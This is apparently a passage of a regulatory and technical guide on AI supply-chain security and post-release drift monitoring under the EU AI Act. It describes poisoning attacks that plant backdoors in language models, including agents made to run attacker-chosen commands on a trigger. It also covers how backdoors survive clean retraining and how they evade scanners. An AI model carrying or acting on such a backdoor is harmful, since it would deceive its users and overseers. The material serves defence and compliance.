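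The backdoors only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared, which would disrupt a service but would not make the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

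Fine-tuning data may be an easier target. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger. A dishonest contractor who supplies a few thousand examples could therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning fewer than a hundred of them.

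Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when it encountered a trigger. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

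Tests without the trigger showed almost no sign of the backdoor. The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses. Those with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

However, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor. A backdoor that triggers a harmful action and has to survive later training seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish. But the attacks also worked better on larger models, and nobody has published the same experiment at the size of today's leading models.

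Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical articles into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the text made models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles about vaccines led to 4.8% more harmful content. The increase is small, but it can affect any patient whose doctor asks the model about vaccines.

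The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* says the models had 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also classifies the parts of The Pile by how easily an outsider could add false information, with web crawls, forums and code repositories listed as vulnerable and the medical literature in PubMed as stable. A provider can use the same distinction when choosing data or asking suppliers about theirs.

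### Tampered models and malicious files

Someone with access to a finished model can change it without touching any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes how altering 1.1% of a language model's parameters planted false biomedical facts in it. The attack was tested on 1,025 false statements and preserved the model's performance on other biomedical tasks. A provider could not detect such a change by inspecting the original training data.

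The documented cases on public repositories mostly involve a cruder attack, in which the model file contains malicious code. Developers have often stored models in a Python format called pickle, which can include code that runs when somebody loads the file. In February 2024, the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One of them gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. A year later, another security firm, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's own scanner had not flagged. Some such uploads may be experiments by security researchers, so the number of real attacks is uncertain.

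These files attack the computer without changing the model's answers, but an intruder who controls a provider's training computer can then alter images, labels and parameters. Providers can largely avoid this danger by accepting only formats that store numbers without code, such as safetensors, and opening unknown files on an isolated machine.

### Documents that a system retrieves in use

The guideline assistant is also vulnerable through the documents it looks up after release. Anyone who changes a dose in one of those documents can change the advice without touching the model or its training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) warns that instructions hidden in retrieved documents are often a more pressing risk for such tools than poisoned training data, and recommends checking where retrieved content comes from.

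The Act is less clear about these documents. Article 15(5) describes data poisoning as an attack on the training data set, and retrieved guidelines are not training data. The draft standard prEN 18282 goes further, because CEN-CENELEC define data poisoning to include "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". (Inference here means using the trained model.)

This wider definition matters because the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection covers only embedded instructions. A guideline that gives a false dose contains no instruction, so it would count as data poisoning but not as prompt injection. Even without the standard, Article 9 would require the provider to address the false dose, since it is a foreseeable source of harm when the system is used as intended.

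### Records, signatures and bills of materials

A provider can start by recording where each data set and model came from, who changed it and when. These provenance records are most useful if the provider can also show that the files have not changed since. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, because any change to the file produces a different hash. The maintainers of six of the ten data sets that Carlini and colleagues examined now publish hashes. Harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash, so users have to discard some good data.

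A digital signature also confirms who issued the file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. A signature protects the provider from impostors and files altered in transit, but it does not show that the signer's training data were clean. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages, its signature would still be valid.

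A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Two common software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data sets. For the X-ray tool, the list might give the name, version, hash and licence of the public image model, the hospitals that supplied images, the labelling firm, and the software used in training. The list helps when a data set turns out to have been poisoned and the provider has to find out within hours which of its products contain a model trained on that data. It does not prevent attacks, and it is only as complete as the information suppliers give. The developer of a public model, for example, may not have recorded which web pages it used.

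### Filtering data and checking labels

Filters can remove suspicious examples before training, but an attacker who can add more poison can offset this. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. Their poisoned documents read like ordinary prose, so a filter has little to detect.

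Scanners that check what users type have a similar problem. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four on inputs for models that generate both text and images. The best scanner caught 70% of the inputs whose trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet, but only 4–6% of those whose trigger was an added word.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text before use. Rewriting could remove an odd trigger phrase, but a faithful rewrite would preserve a false claim about a vaccine.

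For the X-ray tool, the provider probably has the best chance of catching poisoned data by checking the labels. Suppose an employee of the labelling firm falsified 200 of the 200,000 labels. If a radiologist re-reads 1,000 images chosen at random, the chance of including at least one falsified label is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if honest labellers make mistakes on 2% of images, the sample will also contain about 20 honest mistakes, and a falsified label will not stand out among them.

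Having two people label every image independently works better, because each of the 200 false labels would normally produce a disagreement. Honest mistakes would produce almost 8,000 more, and a third reader would have to settle them all. This is expensive, but it improves the labels even if nobody was dishonest. It offers no protection if the two labellers work together or if somebody alters the labels afterwards.

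### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

If a supplier does not share its training data, the provider can still search the model for a backdoor. Several scanners do this by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, found 36 of 41 poisoned language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The test covered only backdoors with a fixed output. It also included so few clean models that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

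The method depends on the model repeating fragments of the poisoned examples when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by a theme and manner of writing. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

A scanner that looks for triggers also misses poisoning that doesn't use one. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a published scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole kind of task. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly lower than the clean models' 0.17. The scanner did extract fragments of the biased content from all 18, so a person reading its output might have noticed a problem despite the low scores.

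Whether an auditor finds a backdoor's trigger also depends on the search method. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for auditors who have a model's parameters but not its training data. In its tests, three methods that optimise an input step by step never found the planted trigger, but found other strings that made the model break its safety rules. Ranking a list of candidate strings by their effect found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this requires the trigger to be on the list.

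Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a backdoor's trigger in the model's parameters alone, without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, traces of the trigger remained in the parameters, but the method no longer ranked them first.

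All these tests used models that generate text, so none gives a detection rate for an X-ray model. A positive result is a good reason to reject or investigate a model, but a clean scan only makes some kinds of backdoor less likely.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

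The proof has two parts, which differ in what the bank can examine:

- **The bank can only run the model.** The company can add a backdoor to any model by means of a digital signature scheme. The backdoor opens only for inputs that contain a valid signature, and nobody can produce one without the key. Even a bank that could compare the model with a clean version would have no feasible way to find a single input on which they differ. This part assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.
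- **The bank can also read the parameters and the training data.** Here the result covers only two simple kinds of model, one using random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers consider infeasible, one about lattices and the other about finding a hidden pattern in random data.

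The second result rules out any general guarantee that a scan will find every backdoor in every model. It does not cover the deep networks that read X-rays, so a provider with full access to such a network might still be able to find a backdoor in it.

Both results also require an attacker who can do more than supply data. In the first, the attacker alters a finished model, and in the second, the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. If training on a given number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and a provider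 rarely has these before an attack, so the result is more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a new model.

The work of Goldwasser and Kaneko together implies that a provider has to trust a supplier more if that supplier trains the model, or can alter it afterwards, than if it only supplies data. Poisoned images from a hospital contain something that a defender could in principle learn to recognise, but a dishonest training contractor might leave nothing to detect. A provider that cannot do the training itself can at least supply the random numbers and ask the contractor to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs require much more computation than the training itself and do not suit a contractor hired for its expertise as well as its computers.

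### Retraining from a trusted copy, and limiting the damage

When a provider learns of poisoning, the safest repair is to go back to data and parameters from before the tampering and retrain. This is possible only if the provider has kept dated copies with their hashes and can work out when the tampering happened. If the poison was in the public image model, clean copies of the hospital images are not enough, and the provider has to replace the image model as well.

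Training a poisoned model further on clean data is cheaper, but it doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after the first round of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive ordinary further training. The German-language backdoor studied by Souly and colleagues did weaken, but slowly, and the rate depended on how the poison had entered.

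A provider cannot be sure of finding a backdoor, so it should also limit the harm one could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. In the X-ray tool, a radiologist must read every image, and an alarm flags images that have waited an hour. Both measures limit the harm from a backdoor, as they do for altered images.

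The provider of the guideline assistant could compare each answer with a trusted source. Alber and colleagues tested a check of this kind that compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of harmful content. About one alarm in five was false, judging by their published F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

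### What the law requires for data and suppliers

Article 10 of the Act sets quality rules for training, validation and test data. The provider must manage matters such as the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and the provider must make them as complete and error-free as it can. The EU's 2026 amendment moved the article's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias into a new Article 4a but left these requirements in place.

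Article 10 does not mention tampering, but its requirement on errors covers deliberately false labels, and its requirement on data origin gives the provider a provenance record. The article does not cover documents that a system retrieves in use, and it is unclear how far it applies to the data behind a pre-trained model. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Read literally, this includes the web pictures that the public image model learned from, but a provider that downloads the model usually cannot inspect them.

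Article 25(4) is meant to give providers the information they lack. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty covers the labelling firm because it supplies a service. It is less clear whether the duty covers a company that only sells a data set, because the list does not mention data.

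The Act leaves the details to the parties. For the X-ray tool, a useful agreement would require the labelling firm to record who labelled each image, report any security incident promptly, and let the provider check its work. Such an agreement obliges the supplier to deliver clean data only if the parties add that promise.

A company that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one has a separate right to that provider's help. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one.

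#### Does the open-source exemption leave a gap?

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. The result for the X-ray tool depends on which model its provider downloads:

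| Model | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray model under a commercial licence | Yes |
| General-purpose model under an open-source licence | Yes |
| Chest X-ray model under an open-source licence | Probably not |

The last answer is uncertain because the 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a third party may supply but not to the list of exempt things, so one could argue that open-source models are no longer exempt. The better reading is that a model still counts as a component, because the words "other than general-purpose AI models" would have no purpose if the exemption did not cover models at all. Recital 89 also encourages developers of exempt open-source components to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its training.

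The exemption releases the open-source developer, but the provider remains responsible. Articles 9, 10 and 15 apply to the X-ray tool in full, whether its image model came from a paid supplier or a student's web page. Article 9(3) limits the risks covered to those a provider can reasonably reduce, but this is unlikely to help the provider, because it can choose a different model.

The provider cannot demand to know what data the open model learned from, who had access to the file, or whether the developer has since discovered a problem. These are the facts a provider most needs when a scan is inconclusive, and smaller projects may have nobody paid to supply them. But an open model is often easier to examine than a commercial one, because anyone can test its parameters and some developers publish their training data. A duty to sign agreements might also lead volunteers to stop publishing their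 work.

The duty in Article 25(4) does cover open general-purpose models, but a developer whose model thousands of companies have downloaded is unlikely to negotiate a written agreement with each of them. Standard terms published with the model might count as a written agreement if they specify the necessary information, but the article does not state this. Article 53(2) also exempts developers of most open general-purpose models from the separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on them. These developers must still publish a summary of their training content, which can help a provider judge how much of it came from sources open to tampering.

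A provider that cannot get the information should record the model's origin as unknown in its risk file. It can compensate with more testing and tighter limits on what the system can do, or decide that the remaining risk is too high and choose another model.

### The poisoning clauses of the draft standard

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 covers data poisoning in clause 10.1 and model poisoning in clause 10.2. Both clauses are divided into the same five kinds of measure as for altered inputs. To prevent data poisoning of the X-ray tool, the provider could have two people label each image independently. It could detect poisoning by comparing error rates between labellers, respond by no longer using the suspect labels, and resolve the problem by retraining from an earlier copy.

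The last subclause on model poisoning is titled "Control - Impact limitation". The emphasis on limiting impact fits the evidence that a provider may never find a backdoor planted by a supplier.

The draft defines fine-tuning data as a kind of training data, so clause 10.1 covers examples from a contractor. The draft's scope repeats the Act's description of model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training". A literal reading would leave out a finished model that the provider installs without training it further. The danger is the same in both cases, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading.

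The draft standard prEN 18282 largely excludes malicious pickle files because it covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary software security to other standards. A provider that followed it alone could therefore check a model carefully for backdoors but still have its computer compromised by loading the file.

Clause 11.4, on testing resistance to poisoning, is short and has no subclauses, whereas the clause on adversarial testing has four. A provider could sensibly test this resistance by planting harmless backdoors in a copy of its training data and counting how many its checks find. If they find 17 of 20, the detection rate is 85% for backdoors of that kind, but the test doesn't measure how often the checks would find a backdoor designed by someone who knows which checks the provider uses.

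## How is a loss of performance after release detected and dealt with?

A year after release, an X-ray tool can miss more cases than it used to, even though its provider checked the data, suppliers and defences beforehand and nobody has changed the model. The provider has to notice the decline and find its cause from whatever data it receives.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be an image and y the right answer for it, here whether the patient has a collapsed lung. P(x) describes how often each kind of image arrives, P(y) how common collapsed lungs are, and P(y given x) how likely a collapsed lung is for a particular image. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use the standard division into three kinds of change:

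| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A hospital takes more of its images with portable scanners |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | A hospital opens a trauma unit, and 4% of images show a collapsed lung instead of 2% |
| Concept drift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Under a new guideline, radiologists report very small collapses that they used to ignore |

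A covariate shift can reduce sensitivity even when the relationship between image and diagnosis hasn't changed. Suppose the tool flags 96% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners and 86% on images from portable ones. If a tenth of the collapsed lungs are imaged on portable scanners, the overall sensitivity is 95%. If half are, it is 91%.

Label shift leaves sensitivity at 95%, because collapsed lungs look the same as before. But a hospital that processes 5,000 images a year now has 200 cases instead of 100, and the tool misses 10 instead of 5. Harm can therefore rise while the tool's measured performance stays constant, so the provider needs to track the number of cases as well as the share the tool catches.

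With concept drift, the tool can be wrong about an image it would have got right a year earlier. Real events usually combine all three kinds of drift. A pandemic, for instance, changes who comes to hospital, how common a disease is, and what doctors conclude from the same signs.

### How much models get worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 data sets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulations, they trained a model on one year of data and then had it make predictions for a later date. Performance declined with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set, even though they had chosen data without abrupt changes.

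Some declines were gradual and others sudden. On one data set, a neural network predicted well for a year before it began to fail, while a simple regression model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the errors became more variable, which an average would hide. The 91% is the share of combinations that got worse, not the amount by which they did. All the models predicted quantities such as temperature or delay, and none took images as input, so the figure is not an estimate for an X-ray tool.

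In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson and colleagues presented the case as an example of drift caused by a change in the patients. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, drift could explain the extra alerts, but patients in the first wave were also very ill, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward.

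*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes another sepsis model, which was trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and then tested on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the original period. One more missed case among 11 lowers sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

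Few providers seem ready to detect a loss of performance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a post-release surveillance plan.

### Feedback loops

A system can also cause its own drift. Suppose the provider retrains the X-ray tool every year on the hospitals' reports. When the tool fails to flag a small collapse, a radiologist who trusts it may overlook the collapse too and report the image as clear. The next version is trained on that report, so it learns to classify such images as healthy and flags fewer of them, and radiologists then overlook more. If the provider measured accuracy against the reports, the tool would appear accurate throughout, because the reports contain the same mistakes.

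A prediction can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the records show an alert but no sepsis. A model retrained on those records learns to treat the warning signs as harmless. This problem affects the X-ray tool less, because a collapsed lung is on the image whatever the doctors do next.

In recruitment, the feedback loop comes from missing data. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, so wrongful rejections don't appear as errors in the training data or in any measure of accuracy.

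Article 15(4) requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The X-ray tool has the same problem, although its provider retrains it only once a year. The remedy is to obtain some labels that the system has not influenced. A radiologist who cannot see the tool's results could read a random sample of images, and an employer could interview a few applicants whom the software ranked low. This is expensive when the condition is rare, because a random sample of 1,000 X-rays contains only about 20 collapsed lungs.

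### Counting misses among confirmed cases

The most direct way to detect a loss of performance is to compare the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of detection methods, describes this approach as clear but better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring, because it needs correct labels.

The wait can be long. Suppose the provider wants to notice a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it has happened. The usual formula for the number of confirmed cases is

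n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85)]² ≈ 43.4,

so the provider needs 44 cases. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At a prevalence of 2%, 44 cases take 2,200 images, which a hospital with 5,000 images a year reaches after a little over five months.

Even this estimate is slightly optimistic, because the formula ignores that misses come in whole numbers. With 44 cases, the provider has to set the alarm at six misses to keep false alarms below 5%, and would then detect the fall only 66% of the time. An exact calculation gives 52 cases, or 2,600 images, which take just over six months to collect. By then the tool will have missed about eight patients at that hospital, compared with two or three at its original sensitivity.

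#### Pooling hospitals, and testing often

If 20 such hospitals use the tool, they produce 52 cases in less than ten days. Pooling their cases works well when the tool's sensitivity falls at all the hospitals together, for instance after a faulty software update. If it falls to 85% at only one hospital, the pooled sensitivity drops from 95% to 94.5%, and the provider would need about 12,000 cases, or six years of data, to notice.

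Testing each hospital separately makes a false alarm more likely overall. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each of 20 hospitals, a single round of tests has a 64% chance of producing at least one. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that control the rate of false alarms across many tests. These methods usually make each test less sensitive, so the provider has to choose between more false alarms and slower detection.

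A CUSUM chart can detect a severe decline sooner by keeping a running total. The provider adds points for each miss and subtracts points for each correct flag, never letting the total drop below zero. To look for a fall from 95% to 85%, it would add ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for a miss and subtract ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11 for a correct flag. Three misses in a row take the total from zero to 3.3. With the alarm set at 3, it goes off at the third miss, so the provider does not have to wait for 52 cases. A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

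#### How large a decline matters

A provider may not care about every decline. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful tolerance. This is sensible, but it can require far more data. If the provider tolerates a fall in sensitivity to 90%, it needs 253 cases to be confident that a system with a true sensitivity of 85% has fallen below that limit. A single hospital would take two and a half years to supply them.

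A decline that affects only a small group of patients takes even longer to notice. If the group makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients, the hospital needs about five years to collect 52 cases from it.

#### When the confirmed cases are misleading

The X-ray tool is easier to monitor than most systems because a radiologist reads every image and so supplies a label. But the more radiologists rely on the tool, the more of its misses they overlook (automation bias), and the more the records overstate its performance. Suppose the tool now misses 15 of 100 collapsed lungs, and radiologists overlook 5 of those 15. The records then show 95 cases, of which the tool flagged 85, so its apparent sensitivity is 89% when its true sensitivity is 85%.

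### Comparing the inputs

A provider that cannot wait for diagnoses can compare recent images with those used to test the tool before release. One measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's original share, e, with its current share, a:

PSI = sum over the groups of (a − e) × ln(a/e).

When the share of images from portable scanners rises from 10% to 50%, the PSI is 0.4 × ln 5 + (−0.4) × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.88. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. In the example above, this change reduced the tool's sensitivity from 95% to 91%. The PSI would have been the same if the model were as accurate on portable images as on others, but sensitivity would not have fallen.

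Two-sample tests check whether chance alone could explain the difference between two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions of a single measurement, such as average brightness. With 100 images in each set, a gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, but with 50,000 in each, 0.9 points is enough. A small hospital can therefore miss an important change, while a provider with plenty of data will keep detecting changes that don't affect patients.

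Whole images are harder to compare than single measurements. Dolin and colleagues list maximum mean discrepancy, a test that can compare many features at once, but its user has to choose how to measure similarity between images, and such tests can lose power as the number of features grows. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues tried three detection methods, partly on chest X-rays from when COVID-19 appeared. Whether the methods detected the change depended heavily on the number of images. Kore and colleagues also found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed.

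These comparisons can miss two kinds of harmful change. Concept drift leaves the inputs as they were, so comparing them shows no difference. And if only the images of collapsed lungs change, perhaps because patients now arrive at an earlier stage, the other 98% of images stay the same and the overall distribution hardly changes.

Providers need to check performance against confirmed diagnoses on a schedule, not only when inputs change. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for changes in the data first, and testing performance if one appears. Their first stage includes a test for concept drift, but that test needs diagnoses too, so a provider that skipped it for lack of diagnoses might never reach the performance test. Vela and colleagues found that some models still performed well when the data drifted, while others failed without any particular change in the data. They concluded that data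 drift alone should not decide when to check or retrain a model.

### Watching outputs and confidence

The tool's own results are available immediately and take no extra work to collect. The simplest measure is the share of images it flags. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of images without a collapsed lung. A hospital with 5,000 images a year then sees about 340 flags, of which 95 are correct and 245 are false alarms. If the sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, the total drops to 330. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 18, so nobody would notice a drop of ten.

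The same measure works well for a different fault. If a new scanner doubles the false alarms, the number of flags rises from about 28 a month to 49, which is noticeable within weeks. The sepsis alerts at Michigan had this kind of problem, and nurses noticed it without statistics.

A fall in the model's average confidence score can also help detect a loss of performance, because it suggests that the model is receiving images unlike those it was trained on. Stable confidence is weaker evidence that performance has held up, because a model can be confident and wrong about new kinds of images.

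Outputs also vary between hospitals for harmless reasons, such as one hospital having more trauma patients. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) therefore proposes a separate monitor for each hospital, with a central program to combine the warnings. This is meant to catch local declines that pooled data can hide, but the paper tested it in a simulation on existing breast cancer images.

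### When an attack looks like drift

A drop in sensitivity at one hospital looks much the same in the statistics whether the cause is a new scanner or an intruder who alters images. The provider needs to identify the cause before responding, because the natural response to drift is to retrain on recent images. If an attacker has altered some of those images, retraining adds them to the training data, and the attack on the inputs also becomes data poisoning.

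Several checks help to separate the two:

- **The model file.** If its hash no longer matches the released version, somebody has changed the model.
- **A sealed test set.** If the tool still flags 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of old images that nobody else can reach, the cause probably lies in the incoming images or the new labels.
- **The scanner's originals.** If a file differs from the copy on the scanner, something altered it on the way.
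- **The pattern of misses.** A new scanner affects all its images from the day of installation, whereas an attacker may choose particular patients or nights.

None of these checks excludes a backdoor that somebody planted before release. The hash would match, and the sealed images would lack the trigger.

Monitoring designed for drift is also a weak defence against an attacker who works slowly. If the alarm is set at six misses in 52 cases, an attacker who causes two misses in that period triggers it only about 24% of the time, because the other 50 patients would have to produce at least four ordinary misses. The provider should therefore keep the affected images as evidence and leave them out of any retraining until it knows the cause of a decline.

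### From the hospital's logs to the risk file

The AI Act divides monitoring between deployers and providers. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the X-ray tool, because a hospital needs just over six months to collect 52 cases and may have deleted the first logs by the time the alarm sounds. The provider should state a longer period in the instructions, subject to data protection law.

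Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the provider where relevant. If the instructions do not ask hospitals to record confirmed diagnoses, hospitals therefore have little reason under the Act to do so. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital should consider this before it connects a new kind of scanner.

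If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

#### Should a hospital switch off a tool that has got worse?

Suspending the X-ray tool could do more harm than the drift. At a sensitivity of 85%, the tool misses 15 patients a year in a hospital that sees 100 collapsed lungs. If 5% of missed patients come to serious harm, that is 0.75 patients a year. Without the tool, all 100 wait in the ordinary queue, and at the same rate 5 come to serious harm.

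The Act probably does not require suspension in such a case. It borrows its concept of a product presenting a risk from the EU's general market surveillance rules, which refer to a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A hospital cannot easily judge during an incident whether a risk exceeds that limit. The provider can judge this in advance and state in the instructions at what level of performance a hospital should switch the tool off, and at what level it should only warn radiologists.

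#### The monitoring plan

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

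Under the article, deployers "may" provide these data, but neither it nor Article 26 clearly obliges a hospital to hand over confirmed diagnoses. A provider that depends on those diagnoses should secure access to them by contract before the sale.

The monitoring system must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of what it must contain (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*). The July 2026 amendment instead requires the Commission to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

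Because guidance is not binding, as an implementing act would have been, providers can design their own plans but lose the certainty that a plan in the prescribed form would be sufficient. If the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, providers of systems with Annex III uses will have three months between the template and the start of their duties in December 2027. The plan has to specify what data the system records and what data hospitals supply, so a provider that waits for the template may have to change its product.

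#### Serious incidents

Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must also report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after establishing that the AI system caused it or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

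The X-ray tool is a medical device, so under this article its provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights, and it handles injuries under the medical device rules. For recruitment software, drift that led to unlawful discrimination could be a serious incident.

Reporting requires a link between the AI system and the harm. The provider does not first have to establish that drift caused a particular miss, which is impossible to prove. If drift raises a tool's misses from 5 to 15 a year, 5 of the 15 would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which by inspecting them.

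After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Retraining the model and overwriting the old version would be such a change, so the provider should save a copy of the old version first.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened the consultation on the draft only on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Under the 2026 amendment, providers of certain systems, including many built on the provider's own general-purpose model, report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

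#### Back to Article 9

Under step (c) of Article 9(2), the provider feeds the monitoring data into the risk management system. At the affected hospital, the probability that the tool misses a patient with a collapsed lung has risen from 0.05 to 0.15. The provider enters the new figure in the risk file, finds that the expected harm there has tripled, and reassesses whether the residual risk is acceptable.

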